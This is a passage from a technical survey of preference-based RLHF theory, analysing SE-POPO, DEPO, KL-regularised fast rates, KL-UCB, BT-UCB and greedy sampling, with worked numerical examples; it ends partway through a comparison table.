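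The lemma may not apply at the start, because π_ref can be far worse than the policies the learner finds. SE-POPO therefore runs POPO several times and uses the policy from each run as the opponent in the next. A run can still improve on a poor opponent. The best response almost always beats such an opponent, so a policy with nearly the same win rate must be clearly better than the opponent.

The table shows one prompt with R_max = 10. The learner ends each stage with a response whose win rate is 5 percentage points below that of the best response.

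| Stage | Opponent's distance from the best | Best response's win rate | Learner's win rate | Learner's distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 81.4% | 76.4% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 57.5% | 52.5% | 0.2 |

A learner that kept the first opponent could also end 0.2 points from the best, but its win-rate error would have to be 0.00001, compared with 0.05 for the staged learner. If the error falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, it would need about 25 million times as many comparisons as one stage.

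In the theorem each stage guarantees an improvement of only about 1 point, so SE-POPO uses about R_max stages. It reaches suboptimality ε with a number of comparisons of order

d·R_max⁷·log(N/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max to the error, and adding up the errors of all the stages contributes another. A third covers the rare cases in which the final opponent is still poor, where the loss can be as large as R_max. The error is thus of order R_max³·√(d/T), which means R_max⁶ comparisons per stage, and there are R_max stages.

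For R_max = 10, the factor R_max⁷ is 10 million, while e^(4R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Even with R_max⁷, the sample complexity is a billion comparisons when ε = 0.1 and everything else is set to one. Li and Yan, whose learner changes its opponent in every round, get a lower power of R_max. Without a KL penalty, their regret bound for a single list of A responses implies a sample complexity of order (A³R_max³ + A⁴R_max²)/ε².

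### What the polynomial bound assumes

Here ε refers to expected reward without a KL penalty. The theorem lets η grow faster than √T, so that the penalty fades, and assumes that the average of log(1/π_ref(a\*|x)) is moderate. The reference policy must therefore give the best response a reasonable probability. This is a substantial assumption for long texts, since even a good answer of several hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability.

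The linearity assumption matters more. It applies to win probabilities, and a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards does not satisfy it, because the logistic function is nonlinear. For a single list of A responses, giving every pair its own weight satisfies the assumption, but d can then be as large as A². The SE-POPO paper also proves a general version that replaces d with a variant of the eluder dimension, measured in win probabilities. For linear rewards, the obvious way to bound that quantity is to convert win probabilities into reward weights, which introduces a factor of order 1/γ² and brings the exponential back. The theorem removes the exponential from the step between win probabilities and rewards, but it does not show that win probabilities are always easy to learn when rewards are linear.

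### Experiments with SE-POPO

Computing POPO's bonus exactly requires fresh samples from the policy during training, which proved extremely slow. The SE-POPO implementation therefore keeps only the part of the bonus that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses. This changes the bonus by at most 1/(2η) times the KL divergence between the reference and the policy that maximises reward, which is negligible for very large η. The experiments used η = 10. At that value, if the reference gives the best response once in a billion times, this bound is already above 1, the largest value the bonus can take, so it guarantees little about the effect of the simplification.

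They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a reward model as the judge, and compared the result with online DPO and XPO. Two of the tests used the training judge, one on prompts similar to the training prompts and one on the AlpacaEval prompts. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, use other judges.

| Method, after round three | Training judge, similar prompts | Training judge, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
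|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO scores highest in every test, but it beats XPO by only 0.3 and 0.6 points when the judge used in training scores the answers. SE-POPO's developers consider this judge's scores the relevant ones, because in practice the same people would label the data for both training and evaluation. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, but the developers also used AlpacaEval to choose the weight α for both XPO and SE-POPO. Both methods produced slightly longer answers than DPO, probably because a bonus that lowers the log-probability of known responses favours longer answers.

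All three methods in the table drew both responses from the current policy, so the table compares only their bonuses. A separate experiment with online DPO bears more directly on the theory. Xie and colleagues describe a general version of XPO in which the second response can come from any sampling policy, and this experiment varied that policy for DPO. The average reward rose from −3.35 after round two to −0.02 after round three when the second response came from the current policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when it came from the initial policy. (The printed table swaps the two round-three averages, but the paper's text and main results support this reading.) The win rates differed much less, at 91.2% and 89.4%. As the theory predicts, a learner that already beats a weak opponent nine times in ten learns little from further comparisons with it. But no experiment varied the range of rewards,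 so how the number of comparisons grows with R_max remains untested.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

POPO's bonus does not depend on which pairs raters have already compared. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that uses this information. DEPO represents each pair by a vector ψ, which joins the features of the two responses, and builds the matrix V_t from these vectors, where earlier optimistic methods used feature differences. It adds a margin proportional to √(ψᵀV_t⁻¹ψ) to the predicted lead of one response over the other before converting the lead into a win probability. The features are the last-layer activations of a frozen language model, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers.

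Their theorem also bounds preference regret. With α of order √T, the main term is of order

e^(O(S))·√(dT/ν),

where S limits the length of the reward weights and ν measures diversity: pairs drawn by any policy the learner can reach must vary by at least ν in every direction. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement on the worst case, but the definitions leave almost no room for one. The vectors ψ have length at most 1 and 2d entries, so ν is at most 1/(2d), and the bound is at least of order e^(O(S))·d√T. Their proof reaches that order without any diversity, up to logarithms. Nor does S remove the problem of scale, because no reward difference can exceed S.

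DEPO's bound depends exponentially on the range of rewards, even though DEPO measures regret the same way POPO does. DEPO assumes linear rewards and builds its margin from a confidence interval for the reward weights, which requires dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues write that this dependence cannot be removed without further structural assumptions. POPO makes such an assumption, that win probabilities are linear.

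The implementation departs from the theory in ways that weaken the bonus. Zhang and colleagues rescale the margin so that its typical size stays near 0.02 in every round, whereas a confidence margin would shrink as data accumulate. They also evaluate it only on past pairs, where it does not depend on the policy being trained, so it can only change how strongly each pair influences the policy. A margin of 0.02 changes that influence by at most about 2%. The printed formula also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, whereas POPO lowers it, but this is presumably a misprint.

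After three rounds in the same setting, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and POPO scored 40.1. Under the training judge, DEPO led by 0.9 points on similar prompts and 0.4 on AlpacaEval prompts. On GSM8K, DEPO scored 78.39, just below XPO's 78.41. Zhang and colleagues' average rewards for the three older methods in rounds one and two exactly match the figures in the SE-POPO paper, so their table probably doesn't independently replicate the earlier ranking.

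The gain was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where the program that passed more tests won the comparison. DEPO solved 65.3% of the easy problems on the first attempt, against 58.2% for POPO and 56.1% for the starting model. It solved 18.8% of the medium problems against POPO's 15.0%, and 9.7% of the hard ones against 9.2%. Labels decided this way are as lopsided as possible, which makes this a natural test for the methods in this section. However, a 2% change in the influence of a typical pair is unlikely to explain the 7-point gain on easy problems.

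### Fixed datasets

SE-POPO avoids the exponential dependence by choosing better opponents, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do. Suppose raters compared responses A and B only with a poor response C, and each pairing makes up half of the data. The reward of one of A and B is 10 points higher than C's, and the reward of the other is 9 points higher. With 5,000 labels, there is a 66% chance that C never wins. The dataset then looks the same whether A or B is better, so in one of these two cases any method picks the worse response at least 33% of the time and loses 1 point of reward when it does.

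This dataset does not look bad under the standard coverage condition, because the coverage norm of both A and B, measured from C, is only √2. Offline guarantees that rely on this norm must therefore include some factor exponential in R_max. The example requires on the order of e^(R_max) comparisons, while the factor 1/γ² in the bound for pessimistic MLE grows as e^(2R_max), so a sharper analysis could still improve the bound considerably.

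A dataset with closely matched pairs is much more useful. If 100 of the 5,000 labels had compared A with B directly, a majority of those 100 would favour the better response more than 99.9% of the time. An analysis can reflect this by weighting each pair in Σ_D by the slope of the logistic function at that pair's own reward difference. The weight is 0.20 for a difference of 1 and 0.00005 for a difference of 10.

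One can also state an offline guarantee in win probabilities, without converting them to rewards. In the example, choosing the wrong response lowers the win rate against C by less than 0.0001, so such a guarantee would be easy to satisfy and would give almost no information about the choice between A and B. A developer who cannot generate new responses but can still pay for labels would do better to have raters compare the good responses already in the dataset with each other.

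## Faster rates from the KL penalty

Most of the guarantees so far require on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, with or without a KL penalty in the objective. With the penalty, a learner can reach a loss of ε with on the order of η/ε comparisons once ε is small, because the loss then depends on the squared errors in the reward, which fall as 1/n with n comparisons.

### From reward errors to losses

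Fix one prompt and let π\* be the Gibbs policy for the true reward R. As the first section showed, the suboptimality of any policy π equals (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π\*). Let π̂ be the Gibbs policy for an estimate R̂ with error D(a) = R̂(a) − R(a), so that π̂ is proportional to π\*·exp(ηD). For s between 0 and 1, let π_s be the Gibbs policy proportional to π\*·exp(sηD), so that π_0 = π\* and π_1 = π̂. Let E_s and Var_s denote the mean and variance over responses from π_s.

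The function ψ(s) = log E₀[exp(sηD)] has first derivative η·E_s[D] and second derivative η²·Var_s(D). Since log(π̂/π\*) = ηD − ψ(1), averaging over π̂ and then integrating by parts gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) = ψ′(1) − ψ(1) = ∫₀¹ s·ψ″(s) ds.

Dividing by η turns this into an exact formula for the loss:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = η·∫₀¹ s·Var_s(D) ds.

The loss is therefore at most η/2 times the largest variance of the error along the path. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced a bound of this kind and used it to prove the 1/ε rate. In that paper's version, the loss is at most η times the mean squared error under some policy on the path.

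The formula suits comparison data. Adding a constant to D for a given prompt leaves the variance unchanged, so it does not matter that comparisons cannot determine the reward level. The variance equals half the average of (D(a) − D(b))² over two independent responses from π_s, which is the kind of error that the likelihood bounds control.

Suppose a reference policy chooses each of the two responses with rewards 0.8 and 0.3 half the time, and η = 1. If the learner estimates the reward difference as 0.6 instead of 0.5, it chooses the better response 64.6% of the time instead of 62.2%, and the loss is 0.0012. Halving the estimation error to 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.0003, a quarter as much. If raters compare this pair n times, the large-sample variance of the estimated difference implies an expected loss of about 1/(2n). An expected loss of 0.01 therefore requires about 50 comparisons, and 0.001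 requires about 500.

### What the earlier proofs gave away

The three-part split from the section on pessimism, applied to π̂, reads

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[D] − E_π\*[D] − (1/η)·KL(π\* ‖ π̂).

Earlier proofs dropped the last term, the KL term, and bounded each of the first two by an average absolute error. In the example, the errors could be +0.05 for the better response and −0.05 for the other. Each average of |D| is then 0.05, so the bound is 0.1, about 86 times the true loss. Dropping the KL term loosens the bound only slightly, because the difference E_π̂[D] − E_π\*[D] is 0.0023, about twice the loss. Most of the looseness comes from bounding the two expectations separately. They nearly cancel, because a small error in the reward changes the policy only slightly, but separate bounds lose this cancellation and fall only as 1/√n.

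This cancellation does not occur under the plain objective, where a tiny error can switch the learner from one response to another. Near ties therefore take many comparisons to resolve, whereas the KL penalty makes mistakes on them nearly harmless. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.01. Without the penalty, a learner needs about 108,000 comparisons to pick the better one with 95% reliability, and it loses 0.01 whenever it picks the worse one. With the penalty, η = 10 and an even reference policy, the best policy gives the better response only 52.5% of the time, and a learner with no data that gives each response half the time loses only 0.000125.

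### Sampling in two stages

The formula measures errors under policies near π\* and π̂, but offline data may come from a very different policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore collect data twice. Their method for preferences works as follows.

1. Draw m prompts, take two responses to each from π_ref and have the pairs labelled.
2. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood and compute its Gibbs policy π̂₀.
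3. Draw n new prompts, take two responses to each from π̂₀ and have these pairs labelled.
4. Fit the reward again to all m + n comparisons and return its Gibbs policy.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below 1/η at every response that π_ref can generate, so that the error changes the exponent ηR by at most 1. The probabilities under π̂₀ and under any policy on the path then differ by a factor of at most e⁴ (about 55). The second-stage data therefore cover the whole path, and the loss is at most a constant times η times the mean squared reward error on those data. Since that mean squared error falls as 1/n, n of order η/ε is enough to bring the loss down to ε.

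With N candidate reward functions and rewards in [0, B], the theorem asks for

m of order η²·D_cov²·e^B·log(N/δ) and n of order (η/ε)·e^B·log(N/δ).

The coverage coefficient D_cov² is the largest ratio of the squared difference between two reward functions at a single response to their average squared difference over responses from π_ref, after subtracting a constant for each prompt. It is of order d for linear rewards and a well-chosen reference policy. The KL penalty does not remove the exponential dependence on the reward range from the last section, which appears here as the factor e^B.

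Only the first stage depends on coverage, and its size does not depend on ε. With η = 10, D_cov² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner needs 10,000 comparisons in each stage, ignoring factors common to both. If it took all its responses from π_ref, the corresponding bound would be ηD_cov²/ε, or one million. Zhao and colleagues also ran a simulation with five responses, a uniform reference policy and rewards that depend linearly on a ten-dimensional prompt. Taking half of the pairs from the intermediate policy greatly reduced the loss for the same number of comparisons.

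Updating the policy only once between two batches fits the way companies collect labels, but the coverage condition is much harder to satisfy. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D_cov² is of order 1/p for a response that π_ref gives with probability p, which can be extremely large for free text. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under a different condition, which limits how much more often than π_ref any policy within a certain KL distance of it may give a response. In that bound the coefficient multiplies η/ε, so the bound no longer shows an advantage from the second stage.

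### How many comparisons any method needs

For ε < 1/256 and η > 4, Zhao and colleagues prove that every method needs at least on the order of

min{η·log N/ε, log N/ε²}

comparisons on some problem. They prove the same bound for direct rewards, where the learner sees a noisy score for each response.

The hard problems have M equally likely prompts with two responses each. At every prompt, one response has reward c and the other has reward 0, and the learner does not know which. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M. Identifying the better response at one prompt takes on the order of 1/c² labels. Without a KL penalty, a wrong choice loses c, so the problem is hardest at c ≈ ε and requires on the order of M/ε² labels. With a KL penalty and a small gap, the loss from staying undecided is only of order ηc². This loss reaches ε when c is about √(ε/η), so the number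 of labels required is on the order of M·η/ε. The two conditions on ε and η keep c below 1/4, as the proof requires.

The two terms of the minimum are equal at ε = 1/η. For η = 10 and log N = 1, they compare as follows.

| Target ε | η/ε | 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the target ε is above 0.1, the KL penalty is too weak to help, and 1/ε² is the smaller number. Below 0.1, the faster rate gives the smaller number, by a factor of 100 at ε = 0.001. The theorem covers only the last row, because it requires ε to be below 1/256, or about 0.004. The crossover falls in that range only if η is above 256.

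### Pessimism on fixed data

On fixed data there is no second stage, so the learner depends on π_ref's coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, show that pessimism can achieve the 1/ε rate when the data cover only the best policy. Their method, KL-PCB, is essentially Xiong and colleagues' per-response pessimism, which subtracts a margin from each estimated reward. Xiong and colleagues proved a 1/ε² rate for it, and the faster rate comes from a new proof.

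With high probability, the lowered estimate is nowhere above the true reward, so D ≤ 0 for every response. Consider how the mean squared error changes along the path from π\* to π̂:

d/ds E_s[D²] = η·(E_s[D³] − E_s[D²]·E_s[D]).

The bracket is the covariance of D² and D. When D is never positive, D² is large exactly where D is low, so the covariance cannot be positive. The mean squared error can only fall along the path and is largest at π\*. The exact formula then gives

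J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2)·E_π\*[D²].

The right side includes only errors on responses that the best policy gives. With margin Γ(x,a), |D| is at most 2Γ, so the loss is at most 2η·E_π\*[Γ²]. The squared margins fall as 1/n, so KL-PCB reaches a sufficiently small loss ε with on the order of η·D_π\*²·log N/ε observations. The coefficient D_π\*² averages the coverage ratio for a single response over the responses of π\*, whereas D_cov² uses the ratio for the worst response.

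Overestimating a response's reward can do much more harm than underestimating it by the same amount, because the learner then gives the misjudged response more often. Suppose η = 10 and the best policy gives some response 1% of the time. If the learner overestimates that response's reward by 0.5, it gives the response 60% of the time and loses 0.21. If it underestimates the reward by 0.5, it almost never gives the response and loses only 0.001.

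The full analysis is for direct rewards. Zhao, Ji and colleagues extend the method to Bradley-Terry comparisons and report the same 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage. This is plausible given the formula, because adding the same constant to every error doesn't change the variance.

Their lower bound for offline learning is min{η·log N/ε, log N/ε²}, the same as in the two-stage paper, and has no coverage factor. They state it for problems with a constant coverage coefficient. But in the construction they derive it from, each prompt makes up a fraction 1/M of the data, so D_π\*², as they define it, is about M. On the problems in that construction, the upper and lower bounds depend on η and ε in the same way but differ by a factor of order log N.

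An example with two responses shows that some coverage factor is unavoidable. Let η = 10, and suppose response A has a reward 0.5 higher than response B, but π_ref gives A only 0.67% of the time. The best policy gives each response about half the time, so it gives A about 74 times as often as π_ref does. Only 1.3% of pairs drawn from π_ref compare A with B, and the rest compare a response with itself. With n comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference has variance 318/n in large samples, and the expected loss is 397/n. If the two responses were equally good and π_ref gave each half the time, the expected loss would be 10/n. To reach an expected loss of ε = 0.001, the learner needs 397,000 comparisons in the first case and 10,000 in the second. No method is more precise than maximum likelihood in large samples, so analyzing the same data differently would not close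 this gap.

### Optimism and logarithmic regret

For a learner that explores, the same covariance argument works with the signs reversed. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study KL-UCB, which adds a margin to the estimated reward in each round and draws a response from the Gibbs policy for the raised estimate. With high probability, D ≥ 0 for every response. The covariance of D² and D is then never negative, so the mean squared error grows along the path and is largest at the learner's own policy π_t:

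J(π\*) − J(π_t) ≤ (η/2)·E_π_t[D²].

The learner draws its response from this policy, so the round provides data where the errors matter. Under pessimism, the errors that matter are those on the best policy's responses, while under optimism they are those on the current policy's responses. Neither case requires the data to cover every response.

The margins are of order √log(NT/δ) times the uncertainty U_t of the response that the learner takes. The earlier √T proof added up the uncertainties themselves. This one adds up their squares, and the eluder dimension d_E bounds that sum directly. For linear features with d = 10 and λ = 1, the sum of squares is at most 138 after 10,000 rounds and 230 after a million. Between the same two points, the earlier bound on the sum of the uncertainties grows thirteenfold. The regret of KL-UCB is of order

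η·d_E·log(NT),

which implies a sample complexity of order η·d_E·log N/ε, up to logarithms in T.

These results assume that the learner observes rewards directly rather than through comparisons. Zhao and colleagues explain that recent work on reasoning models scores answers directly, for instance by whether they are correct, and they expect the results to extend to comparisons. They also extend the algorithm to decisions over H steps with a reward at each step, where regret grows as H² and only logarithmically in T. Tiapkin and colleagues had already shown a sample complexity of order 1/ε for KL-regularised multi-step problems, but their guarantee covers only the final policy, not losses during learning.

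### BT-UCB

Wang and colleagues fill the gap for preferences with an algorithm called BT-UCB. In each round, it draws the first response from the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood reward estimate, with no bonus added. The second response is the one whose reward difference from the first is most uncertain. Regret is measured only for the policy that produced the first response.

The proof starts from the same exact formula. The variance of a quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so the loss is at most

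(η/8)·(largest error − smallest error)²,

where the errors range over all responses to the prompt. Whatever the first response is, the error at some other response must differ from its error by at least half of this range. The loss is thus at most η/2 times the largest squared error in the difference between the first response and any other. The uncertainty of the pair that BT-UCB chooses bounds that error, since no other second response has a larger uncertainty. Adding up the squares over T rounds gives regret of order η·d_E, up to logarithms.

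One can also bound the loss by the range itself instead of its square. This leads to √(d_E·T), which does not contain η. BT-UCB satisfies both bounds, so its regret is of order

min{η·d_E, √(d_E·T)}

up to logarithms. The two terms are equal at T = η²·d_E. With η = 50 and d_E = 10, this happens after 25,000 rounds, when both are 500 and the average loss per round is 0.02, or 1/η. After a million rounds, the first term is still 500 and the second is 3,162.

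With logarithms and constants included, the logarithmic regret bound can be uninformative for millions of rounds. For η = 50, a million candidate reward functions, d_E = 100 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 12 million after 12 million rounds. That is an average loss of 1 per round for rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound becomes informative only after more rounds.

The regret also doesn't measure two drawbacks of how BT-UCB chooses the second response. BT-UCB chooses it only for its uncertainty, so raters may see many poor or strange answers, whereas Xiong and colleagues' enhancer must stay close to the main policy. For text, finding the most uncertain response would also require searching over all possible answers.

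The table lists the results with their type of feedback. It leaves out constants, the exponential dependence on the reward range and most logarithms.

| Result | Feedback | What π_ref must cover | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | Direct rewards and preferences | Every response | (η²·D_cov² + η/ε)·log N samples |
| KL-PCB | Direct rewards, with an extension to preferences | The best policy's responses | η·D_π\*²·log N/ε samples |
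| KL-UCB | Direct rewards | No condition | Regret η·d_E·log(NT) |
| BT-UCB | Preferences | No condition | Regret min{η·d_E, √(d_E·T)} |
| Lower bound | Direct rewards and preferences | – | min{η/ε, 1/ε²}·log N samples |

### Bandits with a few arms

The general bounds are loose for the simplest problem, a multi-armed bandit with K responses, no prompts and direct rewards. Here log N and d_E are both of order K, up to logarithms, so the bound for KL-UCB grows as ηK². Using a separate confidence interval for each response gives a tighter bound. After k observations of a response, its squared margin is of order log(KT/δ)/k. Each response therefore contributes at most about log T·log(KT/δ) to the sum of squared margins, and the regret is of order η·K·log T·log(KT/δ).

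Ji and colleagues study this case in two 2026 papers. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* covers online learning, and *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* covers learning from fixed data.

### Other divergences

The fast rate comes from the curvature of the penalty, so other penalties can produce it too. The χPO objective, which subtracts (1/η)·[χ² + KL], has even stronger curvature. Let π̂ and π\* now be the best policies for the estimated and the true reward under this objective, and define

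v² = Σ_a (π\*(a) − π̂(a))²/π_ref(a).

The chi-squared term is quadratic in the policy. Judged by the estimated reward, π\* is therefore worse than π̂ by at least v²/(2η). By the three-part split, the loss is at most E_π̂[D] − E_π\*[D] − v²/(2η). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the difference of the two averages by v times the standard deviation of D under π_ref. Whatever v is, the loss is then at most

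(η/2)·Var_ref(D),

where the variance is over responses from π_ref. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, the data measure exactly this error. The plain estimate therefore reaches the 1/ε rate on fixed data with no coverage condition and no margins. In exchange, the objective itself charges heavily for any response that the reference rarely gives.

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference policy. Two papers from 2026 study f-divergences in general. Zhao and colleagues study learning from fixed data in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, and Wu and colleagues study preference learning in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. A third paper, by Zhao and colleagues, reports fast offline rates under single-policy coverage for the forward KL divergence,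 which swaps the roles of the two policies.

### The regularised value and the plain reward

All of these fast rates are for the regularised value J, which penalises every departure from π_ref. A policy that is optimal for J can still earn much less reward than the best response. For example, if two responses have rewards 0.8 and 0.3, and the reference policy chooses each with equal probability, the optimal policy for J with η = 1 earns 0.61 on average, which is 0.19 less than the better response. With η = 10, the shortfall is 0.003.

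The plain reward of the learned policy also converges more slowly than its regularised value. In the first example of this section, where the learner overestimated the reward difference by 0.1, the learned policy's average reward is 0.012 higher than that of π\*, and its KL penalty is 0.013 higher. Both changes are proportional to the error and shrink only as 1/√n. They almost cancel in J because π\* maximises J, and small changes in the policy near a maximum have only a second-order effect on J.

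A developer who cares about plain reward can weaken the penalty by increasing η. If π_ref gives the best response with probability p, the best policy for J earns at most (1/η)·log(1/p) less than that response. Setting η = 2·log(1/p)/ε limits this shortfall to ε/2. Learning a policy within ε/2 of the best value of J at the fast rate then takes on the order of η/(ε/2) comparisons, which is 4·log(1/p)/ε². The rate must return to 1/ε² because the problem is again to maximise plain reward. Similarly, choosing η for plain reward in the χPO objective gives the 1/√n bound of Huang, Zhan and colleagues again.

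The value of the fast rate therefore depends on the purpose of the penalty. If staying close to π_ref matters in itself, for instance because it preserves abilities from earlier training, J is the right measure and the fast rate does mean that fewer samples are needed. If the penalty is there only to guard against errors in the reward, plain reward is the right measure, and the fast rate implies little about it.

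The KL-UCB paper cites strong open-source chatbots trained with fewer than 100,000 samples as a sign that the KL penalty improves sample efficiency. But those chatbots also started from capable pretrained models, so the examples do not isolate the penalty's effect.

Li and Yan give a range of η for InstructGPT that starts at 50. At η = 50, the fast rate applies only when ε is below 0.02, for rewards between 0 and 1, and the first stage of two-stage sampling would need on the order of 2,500·D_cov² comparisons. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, D_cov² is about 4,096 even for a well-chosen reference policy, so the first stage would need roughly 10 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

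## Sampling from the plain estimate, without confidence bounds

Wu and colleagues sample from the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood estimate, without adjusting for uncertainty. By contrast, KL-PCB and KL-UCB shift the estimated rewards by a margin, and BT-UCB uses uncertainty to choose its second response. Wu and colleagues prove log T regret online and a sample complexity of order 1/ε offline. They call their method greedy sampling, although the policy is random and does not always give the top-scoring response.

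### How far a policy can move from the reference

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The Gibbs policy for R multiplies each reference probability by exp(ηR(x,a))/Z(x). The numerator lies between 1 and e^η. So does Z(x), which is the average of these numerators over responses from π_ref. Every candidate policy therefore satisfies

e^(−η) ≤ π_R(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ e^η.

If the reference policy gives some response 1% of the time and η = 1, the best policy gives it between 0.37% and 2.7% of the time, whatever the rewards are. With η = 10, the range widens to between less than one in a million and 99.6%.

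When η is small, a learner that continues to sample keeps collecting data on every response that could matter later. Without the KL penalty, there is no limit on how far the best policy can move from the reference, because it always gives the top response, however rarely the reference does.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

Each online round has three steps.

1. For a new prompt, draw one response from the current policy π_t and one from π_ref.
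2. Obtain a label for the pair.
3. Refit the reward to all labels by maximum likelihood, and use its Gibbs policy in the next round.

This is the sampling rule of XPO without XPO's bonus. By the second-order bound from the last section, the loss in round t is at most η times a mean squared error in predicted reward differences. In each difference, one response comes from π_ref and the other from some policy on the path between π\* and π_t. KL-UCB's proof moves this error to the learner's own policy by making every estimate too high. A greedy learner's errors can have either sign. However, the path policy and π_t are both Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1, so their probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Replacing one with the other costs at most that factor, and the rest of the proof adds up squared uncertainties as before. The regret is of order

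η·e^(2η)·d_E·log(NT/δ).

Wu and colleagues state their theorem with the factor e^η, but their proof gives the larger factor η·e^(2η), as Wang and colleagues also note.

Offline, the learner fits the reward once and returns its Gibbs policy. To reach suboptimality ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. Here C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair (a, b) when both responses come from π_ref and its probability in the data. With C = 1, a million candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 200,000 comparisons for η = 1 and 130 trillion for η = 10. Wu and colleagues also prove versions of both results for general preference models.

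### Why the older counterexample still stands

In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, the greedy policy fails however large the dataset is. The example has no KL penalty, but the greedy policy still fails on the same data when one is added. With η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, if the single decisive label is misleading and n is large, the greedy policy gives the two poor responses at least half the time. The best policy gives them only 27% of the time. The loss is at least about 0.12, and more comparisons of the well-studied pair do not reduce it.

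The most important difference is the coverage assumption. C is infinite in that dataset because response 4 never appears in a comparison. Zhu and colleagues require only that the data determine the reward of the best response relative to a baseline. With the penalty, the best policy also gives the poor responses, so the data do not cover even the best policy well. A learner that avoided the two poor responses would lose 0.31. Whether the greedy policy converges depends on coverage, and the penalty improves the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

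### Coverage when all candidates are close together

Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage because C refers only to π_ref. For small η, however, it amounts to all-policy coverage, because data that cover pairs from π_ref with coefficient C also cover pairs from any two candidate policies, with coefficient at most e^(2η)·C.

For large η, covering the reference policy can be much harder than covering the best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and η = 10. The best policy then gives the poor response 0.0045% of the time. If the poor response makes up 1% of the responses in the data, the coverage ratio is 1.01 for the best policy and 50 for the reference policy. The guarantee for pessimism depends on the first ratio, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the greedy method depends on the second. Their coefficient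 C is 2,500 because its maximum includes the poor response paired with itself. The error is always zero when a response is paired with itself, and excluding such pairs would reduce C to 25.

If both responses in every pair come from π_ref, C is 1 and the coverage condition holds automatically. The factor e^(2η) then accounts for all the extra data needed to cover the other candidates. Wu and colleagues do not settle whether this exponential dependence is necessary, but the last section's example of a good response that π_ref rarely gives shows that at least one factor of e^η is unavoidable. If the two rewards in that example differ by 1 instead of 0.5, and the best policy still gives each response half the time, the expected loss in large samples is about 0.32·η·e^η/n. For η = 10, this is about 70,000/n, so reaching an expected loss of 0.001 takes about 70 million comparisons.

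### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues analyse the same online algorithm and remove d_E from the bound. Let S_t be the mean squared error that limits the loss in round t. In every earlier round i, the first response came from a Gibbs policy π_i and the second from π_ref. S_t is therefore at most e^(2η) times the current estimate's mean squared error on pairs drawn as in round i. Since this holds for each of the t − 1 earlier rounds, it also holds for their average:

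S_t ≤ (e^(2η)/(t − 1))·Σ_{i<t} E_i[(error of the current estimate)²],

where E_i averages over pairs drawn as in round i. The likelihood argument from the section on estimation bounds the sum by a constant times log(NT/δ), whichever policies produced the pairs. S_t thus falls as 1/t, and adding 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. The regret is of order

η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

The earlier class with a million responses, only one of which has reward 1, shows why exploration can be unnecessary. Its eluder dimension is at least 999,999. Suppose π_ref gives each response equally often. With η = 1, the best policy gives the good response only 2.7 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses about 0.7 in total over a million rounds. With η = 20, the best policy gives the good response 99.8% of the time, and the same learner loses 0.31 in every round.

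The constants are still large. For η = 1, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues' proof bounds the regret after a million rounds at about 1.1 million. No Gibbs policy can lose more than 0.5 per round in that setting, so the regret can't exceed 500,000 and the bound is not yet informative.

### Greedy sampling or optimism

Ignoring constants and shared factors, the greedy bound is smaller than BT-UCB's logarithmic bound, η·d_E, when e^(2η)·log T is less than d_E. For linear rewards, d_E after a million rounds is at most about 230 for d = 10 and 45,000 for d = 4,096, the number of features in LLaMA 7B.

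| η | e^(2η)·log T at T = 1,000,000 | Smaller bound for d = 10 | Smaller bound for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Greedy | Greedy |
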